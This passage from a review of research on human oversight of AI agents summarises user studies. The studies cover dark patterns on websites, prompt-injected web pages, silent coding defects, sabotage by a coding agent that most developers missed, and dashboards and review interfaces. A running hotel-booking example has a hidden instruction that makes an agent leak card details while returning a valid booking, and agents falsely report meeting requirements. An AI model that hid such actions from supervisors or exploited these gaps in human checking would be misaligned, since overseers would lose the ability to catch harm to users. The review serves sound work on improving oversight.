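| Errors stopped | 27 + 9 = 36 | 9 + 9 = 18 |
| Share of errors stopped | 40% | 30% |
| Bookings in which an error goes through | 54 | 42 |

The people with a plan appear to be worse at intervening because the plan has removed the errors that were easiest to catch. They are just as vigilant as the people without one, and fewer of their bookings go wrong.

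The users who face a problem can differ between strategies, just as the errors can. Careful users are more likely to write a plan that prevents trouble, so careless users will be overrepresented among those who still face a problem. Assigning people to strategies at random doesn't solve this, because the sorting happens after the assignment. A strategy that prevents most problems also leaves fewer interventions to score, which makes the estimate of their success rate less precise.

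The result from Chen and colleagues that plans reduced problems more than they improved intervention could therefore have two explanations. Planning may do little for people's vigilance, or it may leave them with harder cases. The total chance of harm avoids the difficulty because it counts every run:

P(harm) = P(error occurs) × [1 − P(stopped, given that it occurs)]

In the example, this is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 without a plan and 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 with one. This product is the right number for choosing a strategy, but it doesn't measure whether anyone noticed more.

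*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment in which every participant's record contained the same 18 actions by an AI assistant. The task required 11 of them, and the other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the task called for. With this mix, researchers can count both the overreach people allowed and the legitimate actions they blocked.

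At the end, participants saw a list of the actions that had gone ahead and marked each as fine, unwanted or uncertain. This measure has the same selection problem, because participants who had blocked most of the agent's overreach had few unwanted actions left to mark. The list can show which actions people regret, but the number of regrets is a poor basis for comparing permission systems unless the comparison also counts blocked actions.

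### Manipulative websites

Researchers can also use a recording to show everyone the same events. In the experiment on deceptive web design reported in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, participants did some everyday online tasks themselves and supervised an agent on others. When supervising, they watched a recorded video of the agent, according to *Dark patterns have long manipulated human behavior online*, a Northeastern University article about the research. Using a recording makes the comparison between supervisors fairer, but the recorded agent can't react to anything they do.

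Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. The experiment used 16 types, including a default setting that assumed the user's consent and a design that kept information relevant to the decision hidden until late in the process. In one example, an agent built on GPT-4o had to subscribe to a content creator. The page's confusing wording led the agent to treat personalized advertising as mandatory, and it ticked the box without asking the user.

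The researchers first tested six agents without supervision. They recorded whether each agent's written reasoning mentioned the dark pattern and, separately, whether its actions avoided it. Agents often failed to recognize dark patterns, and even when they did, they tended to put finishing the task first. A trace can therefore contain an accurate description of a dark pattern immediately before the agent falls for it, so a supervisor who reads the description can't assume that the agent will act on it.

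The researchers then compared the best-performing agent with people working alone and with people supervising it. The supervisors could watch, override and resume its actions. Human oversight helped the agent avoid the dark patterns, but some of the designs still worked on the person and the agent together.

Supervising the agent also increased people's mental workload, and they experienced attentional tunnelling, concentrating on one part of the display and neglecting the rest. The tunnelling fits the earlier observation that some supervisors watched the agent's conversation instead of the website. The trace itself may cause this problem, because supervisors who are reading it aren't looking at the page.

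Avoiding a dark pattern is not quite the same as detecting it. When a pattern added unnecessary steps to a task, people counted as avoiding it if they finished the task anyway, which depends more on patience than on noticing the pattern. When the pattern was a bad default, they had to change the setting. The criteria also leave out cases where a supervisor wrongly overruled a harmless choice, so better avoidance could reflect general distrust of the agent.

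People working alone also fell for dark patterns, because they took mental shortcuts and complied out of habit. This limits what supervision can achieve, since someone who accepts every cookie notice without reading it is unlikely to object when an agent does the same. People and agents fail in different ways, so a pair can catch some errors that either would make alone, but they also share some weaknesses.

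*The Obvious Invisible Threat* (2025) found a similar overlap with malicious content inserted into web pages. The study covered six types of attack and used 234 adversarial pages, six agents and 39 people. The agents were highly vulnerable, especially to threats that blended into their context, and people were also susceptible to many of the attacks. The paper concludes that simple human oversight may not reliably prevent failures. That is a reasonable inference, but a person who is susceptible to an attack might still notice when an agent falls for it.

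Both studies date from 2025, and the agents in the dark-pattern experiment used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since surpassed. Current agents may resist more of these tricks. The results about people should be less outdated, but supervisors might find the remaining failures harder to catch, because they are rarer and because a trick that fools a better agent may also be more convincing to a person.

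### Defects that pass the checks

*Looks Fine to Me* tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes when nothing on the screen signals a problem. The researchers first interviewed 12 regular AI users. One had stopped checking the system's work after deciding it was doing a good job. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. A third recalled becoming careful again when an AI cited an article that did not exist, which "snapped me out of it".

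The main experiment therefore compared silent defects, which passed the automatic checks, with visible ones, which failed them. Each of 36 people completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct function, one with a silent defect, and one with a visible defect. A comment beside the failed checks pointed out the problem. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality and that code could pass them without meeting every requirement.

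The agent edited the file directly, and participants could then read the code, run it with their own inputs, change it or question the agent. They judged completed pieces of code, as in after-the-fact review, but they did so while they were still working with the agent and could redirect it.

People readily identified the visible defects, but they resolved only 10 of 36 silent defects (28%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51%) in the second. Between the rounds, the researchers showed participants how well their first three solutions had worked, so the improvement could have come from that feedback, from practice or from both.

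Participants resolved 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest, so an average hit rate for "silent defects" depends heavily on which defects the experimenters planted.

In this experiment, programming skill seemed to help more than experience with AI agents, which made no detectable difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. However, people got credit only for defects they fixed, so the results may leave out problems that some beginners noticed but couldn't repair.

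#### What people knew about their own checking

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a warning of failure. In 34 of the 43 failures with a confidence rating, participants had rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 when participants had resolved the silent defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results did not make them significantly less confident in the second round.

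Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's work were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the task in which they succeeded. People may be able to tell when they have checked less carefully than usual, even if they can't tell that they have missed something. If so, asking them whether they checked a task as carefully as the last one would be more useful than asking whether they are sure.

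Self-ratings did better here than in most comparisons between SART and factual questions. This may be partly because people rated something they had done rather than how well they understood the situation. But they gave the rating after finishing the task, when anyone who had just found and fixed a defect had good reason to think they had been thorough.

People also spent longer on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect, an average of 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They spent a larger share of that time not typing, 62% compared with 43%. The total amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish success from failure. A company would therefore learn little about how well its staff supervise agents by counting clicks and keystrokes, since a supervisor who seems idle may be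 reading.

Some participants failed because they ran generic checks that had little to do with the defect, or never tried an input that would expose it, so they had no evidence to perceive. Others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it, which is a failure of comprehension. A more detailed trace would not necessarily help either group. The first group needs help deciding what to test, and the second needs to see which requirement the output breaks.

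#### After a visible failure

Overall, participants caught about two in five silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible one, although the researchers had expected a visible failure to make people more careful afterwards. The timing may have mattered. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

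This suggests that a scare makes people vigilant for only a short time. The evidence is weak, because the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people and the difficulty of each defect affected the results. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But in the sequence with a gap, the silent defect always came last of the three, so people may also have been tired or in a hurry to finish.

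If vigilance does fade that quickly, noticing an obvious error by the hotel agent on Monday will do little to help the user catch a subtle one on Friday. Such brief vigilance would also affect experiments, because a participant who has just found a planted error may be unusually alert during the next few steps.

Malicious changes add another difficulty because the agent's output may be actively misleading. Long and colleagues cite an experiment by Ye, Zou and colleagues (2026), *Coding with "Enemy"*, in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, and 56% accepted malicious code even when a monitor had warned them. Warnings can help people notice a problem, but people may still misjudge it.

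### Keeping track of several agents

Developers often supervise more than one agent at a time. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 experienced developers and found that running three sessions at once was most common. Nobody can read three traces at the same time, so the developers relied on logs, several monitors and home-made dashboards, but they still missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer.

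ParallelPilot is meant to solve this problem. It helps the developer divide a project into tasks that won't conflict, and keeps a log of each agent's work. A dashboard shows which agents are running, which have finished and which need attention, with a short summary for each. To test it, the researchers had 16 developers work on two small applications, one with the tool and one without. For each application, the developers had 20 minutes to complete six tasks with GitHub Copilot's coding agents.

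| Outcome | How measured | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed per minute | Work records | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | Work records | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Noticing when agents finished or needed help | Self-rating, 1–7 | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Having a clear picture of overall progress | Self-rating, 1–7 | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knowing what each agent was working on | Self-rating, 1–7 | 4.00 | 5.06 |
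| Feeling in control | Self-rating, 1–7 | 3.94 | 4.31 |
| Success in redirecting agents | Self-rating, 1–7 | 3.94 | 4.13 |

Developers completed tasks 63% faster with the tool. They also felt much more aware of overall progress and of when agents needed them. Their awareness of what each agent was doing increased less, and that increase narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The small increases in control and in success at redirecting agents were not significant.

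The experiment measured the gain in speed, but the gain in awareness comes from developers' own ratings. They had usually completed more work in the session they were rating, which may have raised their scores. They also worked for the company whose researchers had built the tool, which may have made them generous. But a general wish to please would probably have raised their ratings for control too. With only 16 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in control.

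Even if the developers judged their awareness correctly, they were judging how well they knew the agents' status, not whether the work was right. The dashboard detects four signs that a developer should step in: prolonged inactivity, an error in the terminal, a request for input and a message that the work is complete. The hotel agent would produce none of these at step 14 or step 27. It would appear as "running" until step 40 and then as finished. A supervisor could know which agents were running, waiting or done without knowing that one had sent card details to a stranger.

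ParallelPilot prompts developers to verify finished work before marking it as done, but the researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure verification accuracy. Participants didn't have to review the code, and the researchers checked only that tasks reported as complete matched actual changes. The 63% could therefore include defects that nobody noticed, with or without the tool. When asked which arrangement made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it.

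Some developers thought the dashboard had weakened their grasp of the details. Without it, they had to work out what each agent was doing every time they switched sessions, and that effort had made them remember the information. With the dashboard, one described "giving up my internal representation", and another reported not thinking as hard. A third noticed that they tended to move on instead of asking follow-up questions and inspecting the work.

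These remarks resemble Endsley and Kiris's finding that people who stop making decisions understand the situation less well. The comparison is only suggestive, because nobody tested what the developers knew. A few factual questions would have shown whether it holds. If developers with the dashboard could say which agent was waiting but not which file it had changed or why, the tool would have improved one kind of awareness while reducing another.

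Long and colleagues recommend giving people a short route from the summary back to the underlying evidence. ParallelPilot already links each agent's card to its terminal session, but people may lack a reason to use the link. A dashboard doesn't give them one by marking an agent as "running" in a reassuring colour.

### Asking the supervisor to look

An agent can also pause and ask for confirmation, so that the supervisor doesn't have to decide when to look. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, developed a model for choosing how often an agent should pause during a long task. They then had 48 people monitor agents and repair the agents' mistakes. Participants took about 14% less time when agents asked for confirmation at intermediate points than when agents asked only at the end, and 81% preferred intermediate confirmation.

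The saving probably comes from having less work to redo. If the hotel agent loses the filter at step 14 and the supervisor notices at step 40, the agent may have to repeat 27 steps. With a check at step 20, it would repeat only seven. But each check takes time, so checking after every step would be wasteful and tiresome.

The calculation assumes that people notice the error when the agent asks. Time and preference are useful outcomes, but they don't measure how often people catch errors. People could complete tasks faster and like the arrangement better while approving the same bad steps.

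Frequent requests may also make people less attentive. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop looking closely at what they are approving. They also argue that supervising AI systems erodes the abilities needed to supervise them, because people get less practice at gathering evidence and thinking critically. Their position paper draws on research into many kinds of automation and AI, so it offers a plausible prediction about long-term use of agents, not a measurement.

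The wording of a request may matter as much as its timing. "Continue to the partner site?" repeats what is already on the screen, whereas "This site was not part of your request, and it will receive your card details" supplies the comprehension and projection that people seem to lack. Because the hotel agent hasn't recognized the problem, separate software would have to compare the new address with the original request and prompt the supervisor.

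## Experiments in which people check an agent's finished work

In several recent experiments, people who reviewed an agent's finished work accepted around half of the wrong results. Reviewers may well catch more errors than people who watch an agent live, because they have the whole trace, more time to read it, and no need to guess when to look.

### Three studies of Magentic-UI

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies with Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, people could watch and steer the agent, so they combined live monitoring with review. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting the tuna recipes and pricing the aquarium passes. Among the attempts that finished, the result was wrong in one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium passes.

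The aquarium figure measures how the person and the agent did together, not how many errors people noticed. In six attempts, the agent used an estimated youth price. Three of the six people noticed the error, but all six ended up with a wrong answer.

In the second study, people imagined that they were returning to a task the agent had finished, and judged whether its answer was correct. The researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A cited summary described the result and the process in a short text with links to screenshots. A requirements list set out what had to be true for the answer to be right, ticked the requirements that the agent had met, and listed its assumptions. The full trace was always available as well. The published percentages imply these counts:

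| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Correct answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Cited summary | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements list | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

The requirements list looks best, but each summary was tested on its own set of three tasks, so the tasks alone could explain the difference. In *Looks Fine to Me*, everyone used the same interface, yet success varied far more than that between tasks, from 8% to 75%.

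People also spent the longest with the requirements list and turned to the full trace eight times when using it, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the cited summary. This extra reading may have helped them more than the list itself did. The scoring also differed between formats. Participants could answer "insufficient information", which counted as correct for both of the wrong answers shown with the cited summary but for only one of the two shown with each of the other formats.

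Participants on average liked the requirements list most and the original trace least. Eight of them also ranked the displays by how well each would help them check an answer, and the original trace came first. They seem to have thought that checking requires detail, even though they disliked reading it.

The third study removed the imbalance between tasks. Twelve new participants each checked eight answers, four with the ordinary trace and four with a new interface. The new interface added lists of requirements and assumptions, and linked each item to the relevant lines and screenshots in the trace. Each set of four contained two correct and two wrong answers, and the researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and which tasks appeared with each. One wrong answer said annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art would save a group $195, instead of $265. Participants had about five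 minutes for each answer and could use the web freely.

Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new interface.

### Hits and false alarms in the third study

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues reported accuracy, not hit and false-alarm rates, but their results are detailed enough to calculate both. Twelve people judged four answers with each interface, giving 48 judgements per interface, 24 of wrong answers and 24 of correct ones. The reported accuracies of 72.92% with the ordinary trace and 77.08% with the new interface therefore correspond to 35 and 37 correct judgements.

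The researchers also gave the average confidence for each combination of answer and judgement. For correct answers that people rejected while using the ordinary trace, the average was 1.50 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.71. Two ratings, a 1 and a 2, give exactly those figures. That leaves 22 correct answers that people accepted, so the other right judgements must be wrong answers that they caught:

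35 − 22 = 13

For the new interface, the results include no rejected correct answers, so people accepted all 24:

37 − 24 = 13

The other averages fit these counts. For example, 13 whole-number ratings that add up to 46 have an average of 3.54, which is the published figure for errors caught with the ordinary trace. The counts in this table are therefore a reconstruction, while the confidence ratings come directly from the paper:

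| Outcome | Ordinary trace: count | Ordinary trace: confidence (1–7) | New interface: count | New interface: confidence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer caught (hit) | 13 of 24 | 3.54 | 13 of 24 | 4.23 |
| Wrong answer accepted (miss) | 11 of 24 | 3.64 | 11 of 24 | 4.82 |
| Correct answer rejected (false alarm) | 2 of 24 | 1.50 | 0 of 24 | – |
| Correct answer accepted | 22 of 24 | 5.05 | 24 of 24 | 4.71 |

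The hit rate was 54% with both interfaces, so the whole improvement in accuracy came from two fewer false alarms. Sensitivity (d') would rise from about 1.4 to 2.1, but only because of those two judgements. If two false alarms fell at random among the 48 correct answers, both would land on the same interface 49% of the time.

The study is also too small to show that the new interface made no difference to detection. If the 24 judgements were independent, 13 hits would be compatible with a true hit rate of about 35% to 72%. Each person made two of the judgements, so the uncertainty may be greater.

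The confidence ratings are more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than people who accepted a correct one, so an organization could have asked for a second look at any approval the reviewer felt unsure about. With the new interface, people were slightly more confident about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, so that policy would have been useless. This comparison rests on 11 misses with each interface, and the increase in confidence on those misses could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

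The green check marks are one likely cause of the extra confidence, a possibility that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues raise. The researchers added the marks by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement got a check mark even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met it. In the hotel booking, "refundable" would have been checked off if the agent reported meeting that requirement, even if the screenshot from step 14 showed otherwise. Software that checked each requirement against the page might avoid the problem, but the study didn't test that.

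People caught errors after an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 without it, although the plausible range for this difference includes zero. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) found a clearer time saving with a system that picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them as working pages, with the agent's filters and searches still in place. Fourteen people each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted the answer they believed was correct. They were right in 46 of 56 cases with the system and 42 of 56 with an ordinary interface. When they were right, they took 130 seconds with the system and 168 without it.

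A page that still showed the missing tick beside "refundable" would save the hotel supervisor from having to find the right screenshot. In 96 agent runs the same researchers examined, people needed only about a quarter of the steps to verify the answer. Leaving out the other steps saves reading, but neither experiment shows that it makes people much better at recognizing an error.

Two experiments on other kinds of AI output found hit rates close to the 54% in the reconstruction. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge assertions, lines of code that state what should be true at a given point in a program. The programmers recognized 49% of the incorrect assertions and misjudged 26% of the correct ones, with similar confidence in both cases. Adding explanations did not help overall. In *EduPanel*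 (2026), experts reviewed a three-agent AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors, with a false-alarm rate of 10%.

The similar hit rates are partly a coincidence, because they depend on which errors the experimenters chose. In the teaching experiment, for example, the experts caught 29% of ratings two points off and 55% of those four points off. In all the experiments, though, people accepted correct work more reliably than they caught faulty work.

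### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

In the second Magentic-UI study, six of the 12 participants accepted at least one wrong answer because, they explained, the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical".

The agent's steps were often logical. The hotel agent searches near the venue, filters for refundable rooms, sorts by price and picks the cheapest, as a careful person would. A flowchart could show these four steps, but the error occurs between the second and third, when sorting the list removes the filter. A reviewer who asks "Is this how I would have done it?" will answer yes, because that question is about the plan, and the error arose in carrying it out.

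Six participants also used the process to find errors or gaps. One was checking a list of hikes that at least three people with children were supposed to have recommended, and saw that the agent had never checked whether the reviewers had children. People can notice a missing step by comparing the agent's actions with what they would have done themselves, but it is much harder to notice a step that the agent took and got wrong.

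Evidence can be persuasive in the same way. Four participants accepted wrong answers partly because the display contained supporting material. One said, "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". A genuine screenshot can still leave out the fact that matters. For example, a screenshot of the hotel's price doesn't show whether the guest can get a refund.

In the third study, people cited a reasonable process less often, but they tended to check whatever was easiest to verify. Nine of the 12 checked arithmetic or other details with a clear answer, and often missed an error elsewhere. For example, someone can confirm that the agent added the ticket prices correctly without noticing that one of the prices was wrong.

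These reviewers would probably have done well on general questions about what the agent did and why, because they had seen the steps and understood the plan. A situation awareness test would reveal the problem only if it included a question about the step that failed.

### Where checking breaks down

Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* failed to resolve 43 of the 71 silent defects, usually while feeling confident about their code. To find out why, the researchers used participants' messages to the agent, the code they ran and their edits to reconstruct what they had done before submitting each program.

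One task was to add up what members of a gym-like business owed after charges, refunds and cancellations. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the task's example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily expose this error. Testing a cancelled charge would be more relevant but still wouldn't reveal it. The participant needed to enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the total wasn't zero.

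The 43 failures divide up as follows:

| Where the checking stopped | Failures |
|---|---|
| The participant ran only the required automatic checks | 6 |
| The participant made further checks, but only generic ones | 23 |
| The participant tested for a plausible problem that wasn't the real one | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognize it | 5 |
| The participant recognized the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

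In 34 of the 43 failures, people never produced a result that would have exposed the defect. They could have found it by reading the code, but some defects were tiny. In a program for merging overlapping gym classes, the agent had used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so the program also merged classes when one started just as the other ended. Only one of 12 people resolved that defect, yet the average confidence among the 12 was 4.08.

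The experiment with four oversight strategies suggested that people watching an agent often see a risky action without understanding what it means. That happened in only five cases here. Most failures came earlier, when people chose what to examine. The two explanations overlap, because choosing a test that would expose an error requires some understanding of what could go wrong. One participant who succeeded explained that the supplied example did not test whether the program treated upper-case and lower-case letters alike: "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed."

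People recognized the defect in 32 of the 71 cases (45%) and fixed it in 28 (39%). A study that counts only fixes will slightly underestimate how often people notice errors, at least among people who can program.

Participants made extra checks in about 92% of cases in the first round and 91% in the second, after they had seen how their first three programs performed. But their checks produced evidence of the defect in 20 cases in the second round, up from 15, and they recognized the defect in 19, up from 11. After the researchers allowed for differences between tasks, the improvement in recognition was clear, but the improvement in producing evidence was not statistically significant. Counting how often people inspect a trace would not have detected this change.

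A similar difference may explain why people did better on silent defects right after a visible failure than when a correct task came in between. People who had the correct task in between seemed more likely to keep their checks generic or to misread the evidence from them, though there were only six people in that group.

#### Gaze and physiological signals

Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. Neither reliably showed when someone was about to miss a defect.

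The gaze results show that such a sign can easily mislead. Across all the silent defects, people made fewer fixations per minute when they succeeded (147) than when they failed (167). But the 16 people who resolved one defect and missed the other made about seven more fixations per minute on average when they succeeded. The first result probably reflects the fact that some people move their eyes more than others. An alarm triggered by a high fixation rate could therefore have warned those people even when they were succeeding.

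These were general measures of eye movement. They didn't show whether someone had looked at the faulty line, and a measure of that might be more informative. The heart and breathing measures did not distinguish successes from failures or one kind of task from another. They mostly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on.

#### A procedure for reviewing decisions

If people fail mainly because their checks are too generic, a procedure that makes them look at specific decisions might help more than another display. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) tested such a procedure in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, using an older kind of agent that had learned to play a strategy game. They adapted the after-action review, a US Army debriefing method. For each decision, a facilitator went over what was supposed to happen. The reviewer then identified what did happen, described why, and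 said what they had learned.

All participants knew the domain and had the same game replay and explanations of the agent's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure were, on average, almost six times as likely to find any particular fault. A larger share of the faults they reported were also real, so they weren't just flagging more.

For the hotel booking, the reviewer would have to say before looking at step 14 that the list should still contain only refundable rooms. That expectation gives them a reason to check the filter. Doing this for all 40 steps would take far too long, but a reviewer could do it for the few steps that determine which room the agent books and who gets paid.

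The size of the benefit may differ for language models. The game agent's explanations showed the search through possible moves that produced its decisions, whereas a language model's commentary may not match how it chose an action. The experiment is still encouraging because both groups had the same information and differed only in how they reviewed it.

### Understanding work that passes its tests

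Some studies measure what people understand about an agent's work rather than whether they find errors in it. *Vibe-GUIDE* (Chou, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding interface that adds a live diagram of the project to the agent's chat window. The diagram is organized by what each part of the software does. Parts blink while the agent works on them and stay highlighted after it changes them.

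Sixteen developers had an agent add features to a program that turns plain text into web pages. Half had the diagram, and the other half had only the chat. After three 15-minute tasks, they answered nine questions about the project, such as how its components fitted together. While answering, they could look at the interface but not instruct the agent.

This resembles a real-time probe (SPAM) because the display stayed visible and the researchers could mark the answers. But the questions came after the agent had finished, and the score did not include speed. The score therefore measured what people could work out with the project in front of them, which may not be what they knew while the agent was changing it.

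On the 16 points about features the agent had just built, the median score was 6.0 with the diagram and 5.5 without it, both below 40%. The test may have been hard, but the scores show that having a project on the screen doesn't guarantee that its developer can explain it.

The two groups seemed to know different things, although each earned 44 points in total on these questions. The group with the diagram earned 37 of its points for relationships among components, compared with 27 for the chat-only group, which earned more of its points for the exact location of code. In terms of situation awareness, the diagram may have favoured comprehension over perception. Comparisons between individuals pointed the same way, but with eight people in each group, they were compatible with no difference. An AI model marked the answers, and no human marked them independently.

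The experiment can't show whether understanding the relationships helps people catch errors, because all 48 pieces of work passed their tests. Participants in both groups said they pasted the task straight into the chat, so they could succeed without understanding much. All eight participants who had the diagram said they accepted at least some changes without really checking them.

*AgentGUI* (2026) describes a closer equivalent to a real-time probe for traces. Eight people answered questions about what an agent had done, how it had spent its time and which files it had produced. They answered 93% correctly with a new interface, averaging 90 seconds per question, and 80% correctly with the comparison interface, averaging 145 seconds. This is good evidence, for a small study, that a display can make facts in a trace easier to find. But people knew from the questions which facts to look for,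 and most of the failures in *Looks Fine to Me* occurred in deciding what to look for.

#### What ten developers asked, did and understood

*Beyond the Prompt* (Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen, 2026) compared what developers wrote to an agent, what they did on screen and what they could explain afterwards. Ten experienced developers spent up to two and a quarter hours adding features to an unfamiliar golf application of about 67,000 lines of code. Across six tasks, 136 automated tests measured how much of the work succeeded. After each task, the researchers asked the developers how they had worked and how their solution functioned, and checked the second answer against the submitted code.

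Performance and understanding usually went together. Eight of the ten developers were in the upper half of the group on both measures or the lower half on both. Of the other two, one passed 112 tests but scored 0 out of 14 for understanding and said, "I didn't really look at any files." The other passed only 31 tests but scored 10. So neither working code nor a good explanation of it is reliable evidence of the other.

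The developer who scored 0 had asked the agent to check its own work in 29.5% of messages. Across the whole group, the half with better understanding did so in 15.2% of messages, compared with 21.9% for the other half. Asking an agent for a check may replace some of the checking that would help a person understand the result. It is equally possible that people who already felt lost were more likely to ask.

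Developers with better understanding also spent more time watching the agent work, about 27% of the session compared with 11%. The difference is still about 13 percentage points without the developer who watched most. This is some of the only evidence that links live monitoring with what people know afterwards, but it doesn't show that watching caused the understanding. Someone who already understands the code may find the agent's work easier and more interesting to follow. Screen recordings can't show whether people were paying attention, and the study didn't measure whether they noticed errors as the agent made them.

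### How far the results apply to live monitoring

People in the third Magentic-UI study had several advantages over someone who watches an agent book a hotel. They knew their job was to find errors, and half of the answers were wrong. They could compare a finished answer with the question and go through the trace at their own pace. Many also repeated the task in a browser. This is a good way to check an answer, but a user who repeats the whole search saves little effort by delegating it. Several participants said they would not put in this much effort in everyday life.

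For an error like the missing filter, the 54% hit rate is therefore probably higher than live supervisors would achieve. Live supervisors do have the advantage of seeing each step in context as it happens. Someone who watches the list grow from 23 rooms to 61 may wonder why, while a reviewer who opens a later screenshot sees only a list of 61 rooms. None of these experiments gave the same errors to both live supervisors and reviewers, so the size of either advantage is unknown.

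The hit rates apply even less well to the hidden instruction at step 27. The experiments used wrong answers and defective code, so the fault was in the finished work, but a prompt injection can leave the result intact. The hotel agent might give the user's card details to a stranger and then return a valid booking at the right price. A reviewer who judged only the booking would be right to call it correct. Finding the error requires reviewing what the agent did before it returned the booking.

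A requirements list could also help during the run. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose an overview that stays visible and updates as the agent works. After step 14, such a list could change "refundable" from met to unknown, and the supervisor would have 24 steps to restore the filter before the payment. To update the list, the software would have to read the filter on the page, because the agent's action line records only the sorting.

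## Evidence from agents in everyday use

Outside experiments, people who use an agent usually want only the result and can ignore the trace. Interviews, observations and usage logs show how people behave when no experimenter has asked them to check the agent's work. These sources rarely show how many errors people miss, because nobody planted or counted the errors.

### Whether people read the trace

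Most developers don't seem to read the activity trace while the agent is running. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, 12 of them daily. They described four kinds of oversight. They restricted the agent before giving it a task, for example by listing things it must never delete. They planned the work with it and broke large tasks into small ones. They occasionally monitored it live, and they reviewed what it had produced.

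Most of the developers never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted during a run, and the others mostly skimmed it. The researchers suspect that live monitoring seemed unnecessary on small tasks because the agent finished quickly and the developer could check the result. Developers who did suspect trouble often relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long run.

Developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed finished work. They checked the plan and assumed the agent had followed it, spot-checked summaries and file changes, and treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and said the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident if the answers agreed.

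Each shortcut saves time but misses certain errors. The silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* all passed their tests, and a second agent can make the same mistake as the first. Some developers were stricter with important work. One read and approved every line because colleagues would rely on that developer to know how the code behaved.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, and all were fairly experienced with agents. Their accounts of their own habits may also be inaccurate. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) directly observed people, but only four software engineers, who used an agent called Cline to write a script that copied data between Excel files. Three read the plan carefully and one skimmed it. Once the agent was working, two looked away from the laptop. A third, faced with a screen full of output, said,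 "I'm not reading all of that."

Afterwards, the engineers answered questions without access to the code. None could say how many functions the script had, and only two understood what the first function did. The questioning resembles a freeze probe (SAGAT), except that it happened only once, after the work. Asking for the number of functions is also a poor test of situation awareness, since a person can supervise the task well without knowing how many there are.

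The engineer who refused to read everything still noticed inconsistencies in the output and had the agent correct them. Ignoring the trace would work less well for the hotel agent's error at step 27, which may not show in the booking.

In the computational biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, the researchers didn't watch agents continuously either. They examined the outputs and logs after the tasks had run. In one task, an agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The lead researcher checked the result with a simple plot of the positions of the two front legs. A fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis.

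An expert can make this check at a glance, but it misses some errors. For example, Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the plot would still look plausible. A similar check works for the hotel booking, because sorting the rooms should not change how many are listed. A supervisor who knew this could catch the missing filter at step 14 from the room count alone, though the count would not help at step 27.

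People who review an agent's code carefully may pay less attention to its actions than to the code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. This gap is serious because an agent can read a password file or delete data without leaving any sign in the code it delivers.

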